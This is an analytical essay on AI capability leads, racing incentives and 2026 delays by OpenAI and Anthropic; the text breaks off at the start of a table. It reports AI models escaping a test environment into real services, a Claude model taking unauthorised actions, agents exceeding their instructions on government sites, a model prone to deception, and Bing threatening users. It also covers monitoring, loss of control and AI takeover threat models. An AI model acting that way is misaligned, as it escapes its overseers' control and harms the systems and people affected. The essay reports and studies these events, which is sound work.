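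Other estimates compare closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks they can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares skills such as hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open model's score and finds when a public closed model first reached it.

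| Follower | What the estimate compares | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Best open-weight model for cyber | Cyber skills (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
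| Best open-weight model (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | General capability (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | General capability (Raschka) | 177 days |

By these estimates, AI leads are closer to the five months Britain took to retaliate with chlorine gas after Germany first used it than to the four years of the American atomic monopoly. In 1949 the United States still had a large lead in bombs even though the CIA's best guess of when the Soviet Union would have one was wrong by almost four years, whereas an AI company that misjudges its rival by four months may have no lead left.

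#### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The Stanford report put the American lead at 2.7% in March and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. China has never been ahead on Epoch's index, however.

Estimates of an AI lead can differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an earlier Stanford finding that the gap shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure came from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On its rating scale, a 2% gap means voters prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time. But people asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters a great deal on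 hard ones. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours.

The choice of tests matters too. scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests that Kimi's developer published in July, but beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for every period, because each test reflects the time when it was designed. Once most models get nearly full marks on an old test, it can no longer show who is ahead.

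The measurement date can also change the size of the lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it suddenly shrinks. A leader that assumes rivals will need 93 days to close a 93-day gap could be caught much sooner.

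A gap in ability doesn't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026 would equal seven months of progress, but the measured lag was only four months. The most likely explanation is that the leading models improved faster than usual in 2026.

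These estimates cover only public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. A company knows how good its own unreleased models are but not how good its rivals' are, so it may overestimate its lead.

### What a rival gains from the leader's model

After Britain recovered a single German magnetic mine, its scientists could take the fuse apart. A customer can't take apart a closed AI model, because the model stays on its owner's servers and sends back only answers. But a rival can still use distillation, which means sending the stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This saves the rival much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like.

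According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts for distillation. Anthropic's head of national security policy also told the Senate that Chinese labs use distillation (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has an interest in stressing the problem, because it competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. But even without distillation, catching up is usually easier than leading, because the follower already knows what is possible.

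A follower that uses distillation still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it, and it learns from answers that the leader could already produce. It is therefore more likely to close the gap than to overtake the leader.

A lead in AI can end at once if someone steals the model's weights and has the chips and skill to run the model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and the paper calls it very unlikely that they will reach level four or five within a few months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a thief could overtake the leader by being less careful with the stolen model.

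A leader can largely prevent distillation by not releasing its model, but an unreleased model can still be stolen. A leader that waits with weak security may therefore waste its lead.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and its rival has a 10% chance each month of stealing the weights and ending the lead. On average, the leader keeps its advantage for 4.2 of the six months. If it spends the first month only on security, and the risk then falls to 2% a month, it still gets an average of 4.2 useful months. With a twelve-month lead, the same work raises the average from 6.5 useful months to 8.8. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest that a long lead is more worth protecting than a short one. According to Rojas, Amodei gave the security of model weights as one reason for Anthropic's delay and said that no specific incident had prompted it.

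Governments can also try to lengthen the lead. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that if the United States and its allies stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, much longer than most of the gaps in the table.

### What the leader gains from using it

Most weapons lose value with use. An army can fire a rocket only once, and the foil that confused German radar lost much of its effect within weeks. But an AI model can make its owner stronger each time someone uses it. Cloutier and colleagues credit coding and similar tasks with raising Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. That revenue can pay for more chips and researchers.

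A company can also use a model to help build the next one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They point out that even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The atomic bomb gave the United States no comparable advantage, because a bomb could not be used to design a better one.

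Using a model inside the company also reveals little to rivals, much as firing the proximity fuze over the sea kept the enemy from recovering duds. A leader in AI therefore has a much stronger reason to start using an immature model internally than an army has to use an immature weapon in battle.

### If the system turns on its owner

Internal use can also be the most dangerous kind. If an AI model with a hidden fault helps build its successor, the fault may spread to later models. Poison gas that blew back harmed the soldiers who released it, but it didn't affect the design of the next gas. Hendrycks and colleagues think that with today's safeguards, losing control would be the most likely result of handing AI research entirely to AI at full speed.

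Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the AI race with the first atomic test, before which some American physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and calculations put the chance below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10% because losing the race seemed worse. The physicists could also calculate their risk from known physics, but no one has an equally reliable way to calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

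### Who decides

Presidents and generals decided when to use most of the weapons in the last two sections, but the head of a company can decide when to train or release an AI model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) shares a head of state's fear of leaving AI to authoritarian powers, but he also worries about commercial pressure, which a general doesn't face.

A company that leads in AI can slow its own work, but its government controls exports and decides how to respond to an attack. A foreign government may also see the company's lead as a lead for the company's country, even if the company has no military plans.

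### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Whether a rival should fear a short lead depends on what the leader can do with it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage. He compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that billions of AI researchers could make a century's military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive. These AIs might invent ways to find nuclear submarines or intercept missiles, and so disarm a nuclear power. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

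How much a leader can gain from a short lead depends heavily on the speed of research. If research became ten times faster, a leader four months ahead could make what used to be 40 months of progress before its rival reached the same starting point. Gaining 25 years of progress in those four months would require research to run 75 times faster. But Aschenbrenner suggests that early superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down a rival's forces, and he doesn't claim that a leader would need a gap as large as the one in the Gulf War.

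Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that a clever system could win so easily, noting that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and even simple nets. An army would have to keep replacing the machines it lost, so its factories would limit what its AI could achieve. A new system would probably also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit, which is a reason not to rely on an immature one. Above all, a rival that kept even a few nuclear weapons could still retaliate. James Fearon argues similarly, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, that a leader could never test a disarming strike under real conditions and that its rival could use decoys or keep its systems off the network.

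These objections are convincing for anything that has to be manufactured, since a few months is very little time to build thousands of drones or interceptors. They are weaker for hacking, which needs no factory. Weisiger accepts that hacking is where AI is most likely to outperform people, but says hacking can't reliably reach systems with no outside connection. He wrote before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so he may have underestimated how soon AI would become good at hacking.

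Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the leader would get far enough ahead. They argue that being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate anyone, even if being fifteen steps ahead would be. The leader would also have to stay in control of its AI, which becomes harder the faster the AI improves. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for an advantage that lasts only months. That is a good argument at the present pace of progress, but it doesn't address Aschenbrenner's claim that much more might happen in those months.

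Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an advantage weaker than complete dominance, where a rival's nuclear weapons remain usable but the leader can overpower the rival in other ways, perhaps by disabling its power grid. A short lead seems more likely to provide this weaker advantage, which could still frighten a rival a great deal.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how doubts about dominance affect the decision to race. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

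| Outcome | If racing looks safe and decisive | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the last column, a side gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, though it should still race against one that is racing. So even if both sides come to doubt that a lead would be decisive, each will hold back only if it also believes the other will.

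### When might an AI lead provoke an attack?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of their study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash describe the conditions that create pressure to attack a rival's AGI project. They judge the danger greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's advantage will last.

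The newsletter Import AI notes that experts want governments to understand how powerful AI may become, but that leaders who are convinced of this may be more willing to attack. If Weisiger is right that the advantages would be limited, persuading leaders of this would make war less likely. Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that leaders' beliefs matter whether or not they are true.

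In the standard theory of preventive war, one side is declining and the other is rising. In AI, each side may think it is the one declining. The leader may expect its rival to catch up through distillation or theft, while the rival may expect AI to speed up the leader's research and make the lead permanent. Both would then have a reason to attack early.

Iraq had one main reactor when Israel bombed Osiraq, whereas a country may have many data centres, and an AI developer can keep copies of its weights in several places. Bombs also can't destroy what researchers have learned. But a short delay could matter more in AI. Setting Iraq back by four months would have achieved very little, while four months might be an AI company's entire lead.

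Data centres have already become targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though during a war that had other causes.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished.

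A rival could begin by spying and then secretly interfere with training. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this describes the present situation, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very hard. For example, a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

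They suggest that states keep the arrangement stable by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, putting large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that a rival doesn't attack a data centre that only runs ordinary consumer services.

#### Objections to the proposal

The RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the proposal. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't believable. Spies would also struggle to find out how close a rival was to superintelligence, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it. The paper warns that the result would be a standing threat to start a war under conditions that neither side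 could define.

The objection about the number of targets applies most strongly to bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that bombing would probably be unnecessary, and hackers might be able to ruin a training run without destroying anything. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies may become much better at stopping hackers. A rival might then be left with only missiles, so the security that protects a leader from theft could make sabotage more dangerous.

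They also doubt that sabotage could stop AI progress for good, because better chips and training methods will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without huge data centres. They still see some value in a temporary delay if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage seems close.

#### The Rideout alternative

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, however it happens, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. They took the idea from the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to survive an attack and so had less reason to fire first.

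Rideout aims to help a country survive coming second, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A country that expected to survive would have less reason to rush an unsafe system or attack the leader. In the second section's example, Rideout raises F, the payoff if the rival goes first. This is possible only if AGI doesn't give its owner complete dominance, so Rideout makes sense if Weisiger is right but could fail badly if Aschenbrenner is.

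### How fear of attack changes the leader's timing

A leader that fears sabotage may hurry to deploy. In the second section's example, the leader should wait if its rival has a 10% chance each month of deploying first, but should deploy at once if that chance is above 15%. If sabotage would also leave the leader with nothing, a 5% monthly risk of sabotage on top of the 10% risk would cancel out the benefit of waiting.

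That result assumes the danger ends when the leader deploys its system. If the rival would attack only after the leader crossed a clear line, such as letting AI do its research unsupervised, the leader would be safer stopping short of it. So the same threat can make a leader wait if it knows what would provoke an attack, and rush if it doesn't. RAND's objection that there is no clear threshold is therefore especially serious.

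The leader might instead hide its progress by training a model secretly and using it only inside the company, which would also stop rivals from distilling it. To outsiders, this might look like waiting. But a rival that can't see the leader's work may attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's account of secret weapons programmes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system there.

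The leader might instead try to reassure its rival. Mueller's suggestions include being more open about its work and sharing technology. Openness is difficult because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection, civilian and military AI are often almost identical, so inspectors would see economic and military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors that would report only whether a project was keeping to agreed limits. This would work only if both sides trusted the inspectors.

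Slowing down might reassure a rival too, if the rival could see it. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues instead that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period when nobody knows who has what. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race staying open, and a leader that feared attack would have good reason to keep its progress secret.

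## What have leading AI companies done with unfinished models?

The leading AI companies have each rushed some unfinished models and held others back. Before 2026, most of the delays they announced were to public releases. In 2026, they also began to delay training.

### From GPT-2 to Bard

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote more fluent text than any earlier model. The company published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was only slightly ahead, since two computer science graduates built a model of the same size that August. Waiting also did it little harm, because it wasn't yet selling a product.

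Anthropic gave up more in 2022. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had its first Claude model about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back at a commercial cost. ChatGPT came out on 30 November and had about 100 million users within two months, by one widely quoted estimate. Anthropic didn't offer Claude to customers until March 2023. It could have been first to market, but it probably wasn't ahead in ability, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. As a small company with few chips, Anthropic might not have matched ChatGPT's success even if it had released Claude first.

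OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before announcing it in March 2023. OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals, but according to the New York Times, its executives feared that another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, so they had staff build ChatGPT from an older model in about two weeks. OpenAI protected its lead by rushing out the weaker model while it continued testing the stronger one.

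ChatGPT's success made other companies hurry. Microsoft, an OpenAI investor with only a few per cent of the search market, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which reached the public five weeks before OpenAI announced it. It threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him, and within ten days Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

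Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about astronomy, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that a Google executive had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. Google was trying to catch up in chatbots and Microsoft in search, so these launches are better evidence that followers rush than that leaders do.

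### Reports of shorter tests

OpenAI's lead shrank in 2024 and 2025, and more reports of rushed testing appeared. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had to fit the main safety tests into one week, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model would pass. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

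That April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but one of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had turned up only two months into testing.

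Better evidence of a rush comes from December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, and Altman had told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees asked for more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, and executives overruled them. That comes close to the first section's standard for rushing, although the employees seem to have been worried about the model's quality rather than danger. But OpenAI had already lost much of its lead, so it was trying to regain an advantage rather than use one before it disappeared.

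In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests. It was behind in the open-weight market. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced a new model the same week (Particle.news, *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*). But OpenAI could never take the weights back after publishing them, so it had the same reason to wait as the owner of Pindyck's widget factory. It released the model in August.

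### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules about which dangerous abilities to test for and which safeguards a model needs before work on it can continue. Several have added exceptions for competition.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a clause to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, or was about to. Its reason was that it would then be adding little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures.

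OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles Tan's model, in which the danger doesn't affect a racer's decision if its rival is going ahead anyway. A company that is clearly ahead can't use OpenAI's exception, because nobody else has released a comparable model. It might be able to use Anthropic's, which also covers a rival that is only close.

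Anthropic has changed other rules too. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It made a bigger change in February 2026 when, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it rolled back a commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

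Under its revised policy, if Anthropic is ahead, it is to delay development and deployment until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up its lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction on LessWrong, quotes this real rule. Similarly, the front team in Armstrong and colleagues' model spends its whole lead on safety, but no more than that.

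Under that rule, a company with a two-month lead could delay for at most about two months, whatever its tests found. The company can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it will stop waiting too soon if it overestimates how close those rivals are.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, two months after weakening its promise to pause, Anthropic chose not to put Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, on general sale. The company was ahead in hacking ability at the time. If its lead over open-weight models was close to Barry's later estimate, the partners who received Mythos had about six months to find and fix weak points before anyone could download a model able to exploit them.

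This is one of the few cases in which a leader clearly used its lead to reduce a danger. Safety may not have been the only reason, though, since a company short of chips might also have restricted a large and expensive model.

The government restricted access to Anthropic's models too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. So customers may be unable to use a model even when its developer thinks it is ready.

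### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide to slow AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules rather than private companies acting alone.

A month later, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

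On 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on a new model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Astra was not involved in the July incident. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards.

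OpenAI said these measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It had also set up automatic monitoring of its models' behaviour. Staff were expected to stop an activity if it set off the most serious kind of alarm and they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models being monitored. It will keep using computing power for as long as it continues, so this may matter more than the two lost weeks.

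It is unclear whether OpenAI was ahead at the time. Astra may have been better than anything Anthropic was selling, but Anthropic also had unreleased models. Still, OpenAI accepted some risk of losing ground by slowing down before its rivals had agreed to do the same. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). This was a shift from the company's position in June.

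Despite the slowdown, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, calls OpenAI's release pace breakneck. OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra before it slowed the work, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the launch.

#### Anthropic's pause that summer

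On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models with the safeguards the report described. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents reported in late July had prompted the pause. In one, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a security test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

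Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, though neither company had announced an agreement to stop together. If both lost a similar amount of time, neither gained much on the other. But each company decided to pause without being able to count on this, so the overlap doesn't necessarily explain their decisions.

### A second halt and a cancelled model

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it halted training of its latest models. It did not say when training would resume. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

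The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its authority to finish a task.

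OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But an AI agent that works alone for longer has more chances to mislead its users or do things they didn't ask for, so these faults mattered most in the kind of work OpenAI had improved the model to do. In the second section's terms, the next version was more capable but less likely to work safely, which is a reason to reject it even if a rival is close.

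OpenAI could wait because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier. A small update would mostly have taken sales from that nearly new model, much as a new class of battleship would have replaced ships Britain already had. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an improved model than originally planned.

Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves some credit for the decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. A company under more pressure could have seen the same test results, added a warning and released the model anyway. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside OpenAI could have required the cancellation.

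### Anthropic's delays in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes several separate delays, which press reports often confused. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as one to the latest model's public release. But the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces is about the next model's pretraining, which Anthropic had moved from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this delay correctly.

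The hold on releases was a different decision. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough. The hold had delayed some launches and would end when the filters improved, but he did not say how long it would last.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model. Staff could use it only in limited ways while the company continued testing it and strengthened its monitoring.

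The three decisions show different kinds of waiting. Anthropic held back finished or nearly finished models because it had found faults in the filters around them. When it delayed pretraining, it was waiting for safeguards to improve before starting a new model. This can prevent a dangerous model from ever being created, so no one can steal it or use it too early. It also delays the company's chance to study the next model and learn about its faults.

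Anthropic was at or near the front when it made these decisions. Amodei writes in his essay that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he thinks, circumstances leave it little choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

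The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss as a gesture, because those employees could otherwise have spent the six weeks preparing a more capable model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was still moving the more than 100 others whom Amodei mentioned, including several senior leaders.

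### What waiting cost and what it earned

The most visible reaction to a delay was in Anthropic's share price, though it was already very volatile. The company had sold shares to the public at $83 on 19 November. They fell about 6% in early trading the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and touched $73.85 the following week. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that they rose more than 10% in the last session before Amodei's essay appeared.

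On 30 November the shares rose roughly 7% at the open and finished the day up 15.9%, at a record $106.45. The essay came out before trading began, so the 7% rise is closer to an immediate reaction to it. Even that is hard to interpret, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report, says that Anthropic's value grew by $190 billion that day. The report suggests that investors welcomed the safety measures and that some bought because the shares had recently been cheap. Alphabet also gained 7.4%, and several cybersecurity companies gained 8% to 12% after Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a type of encryption.

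Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay had ruined Anthropic's prospects. This doesn't show that they paid $190 billion for caution, since they may have cared more about the encryption news, or concluded that a company willing to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead. Google's experience with Bard gives companies a better reason to fear rushing, because investors could see the mistake and Alphabet's shares fell at once.

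A company can also earn its employees' goodwill by waiting. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the slowdown. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices, and that he asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says this makes other companies more interested in the same practices. Researchers are scarce, so attracting and keeping them could make up for some of the lost time, though Amodei, as a chief executive, has an obvious reason to credit his company's safety practices.

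Most of the costs aren't public. OpenAI hasn't published how much its August measures cost, and Anthropic can't know how many customers would have bought the models it held back. The best evidence of a large loss still comes from 2022, when Anthropic held back the first Claude and OpenAI became the company people associated with chatbots.

### Other reasons for the delays

Much of what happened in the summer was a response to incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after their models broke into real systems, and OpenAI stopped again after the problems with government websites. In each case the company had learned something bad about its models, so it could have had good reason to wait even if it had never thought about pacing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan in September, called for predictable, verifiable slowdowns across the industry instead of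 ad hoc decisions.

Incidents explain the November delay less well, since Amodei said that none had caused it. But Anthropic had spent months investigating earlier incidents, and those incidents probably influenced the higher standard it now set itself.

Political pressure was growing at the same time. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) says in its headline that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate before OpenAI's August slowdown. Lawmakers pressed for restraint again in September. By the end of November, Democrats had won control of Congress, and their House leader had promised to make AI regulation a priority. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noticed that Anthropic's six weeks would end around the time the new Congress took office.

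In the same essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and limits on the pace of development, which doesn't fit the idea that a company might slow down to avoid strict laws by showing that it can regulate itself. The AI Daily Brief lists critics' objections to a similar request, the summer's open letter, including that the companies wanted rules that would suit them and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The pauses partly answer that last objection.

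#### Publicity

Both companies had share sales to prepare for and benefited from looking responsible. Nolan wrote in September that they seemed to be competing to look more careful about safety without slowing enough to lose customers. An analysis from Fudan University in China similarly treats Anthropic's call for an option to pause, along with its work on defence and cybersecurity, as part of a long campaign to position itself.

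Publicity probably affected when and how the companies announced their delays, but that doesn't show the delays were fake. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after OpenAI had announced one, and by then Anthropic had already accepted the delay.

Other readers of StanislavKrym's post argued that a false claim would be dangerous for Anthropic, because an employee might expose it and the company would lose the trust it had built. Anthropic also had outside evaluators, including METR, working inside the company with access similar to employees'. They might notice if pretraining went ahead in secret, but they would find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic would have started in November.

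#### A model that wasn't good enough

A company might also cite safety as its reason for holding back a model that had disappointed it in other ways, and OpenAI may have done this with GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or ignores its instructions, so the faults that made the model unsafe also made it a worse product. Nothing in the reports suggests that it was weak at the tasks themselves, and OpenAI had expected a major improvement, but the company hasn't published enough results for outsiders to check.

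This explanation can't account for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, because the model didn't exist yet, though the delay may still have suited the company's ordinary schedule. The explanation partly fits the hold on general release. The fault was in the filter, and Anthropic could have released the models with weaker protection if it had been desperate for sales.

#### Rivals that were slow as well

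Anthropic may have waited in November partly because waiting then would reduce its lead only slightly. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Chinese companies were falling behind because distillation had become harder, and that OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic because of its own safety problems in the autumn. If he is right, the six-week delay shortened Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks.

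In the second section's worked example, this corresponds to a lower monthly chance that the rival goes first. It's a rational reason to wait, and it doesn't make the delay insincere. But it means the 2026 delays aren't good evidence of what either company would do if its rival were moving at full speed. OpenAI behaved quite differently in December 2025, when Google was doing that.

### Did internal use slow as much as release?

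The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have slowed in 2026. A company may have taken other steps without announcing them.

| Episode | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
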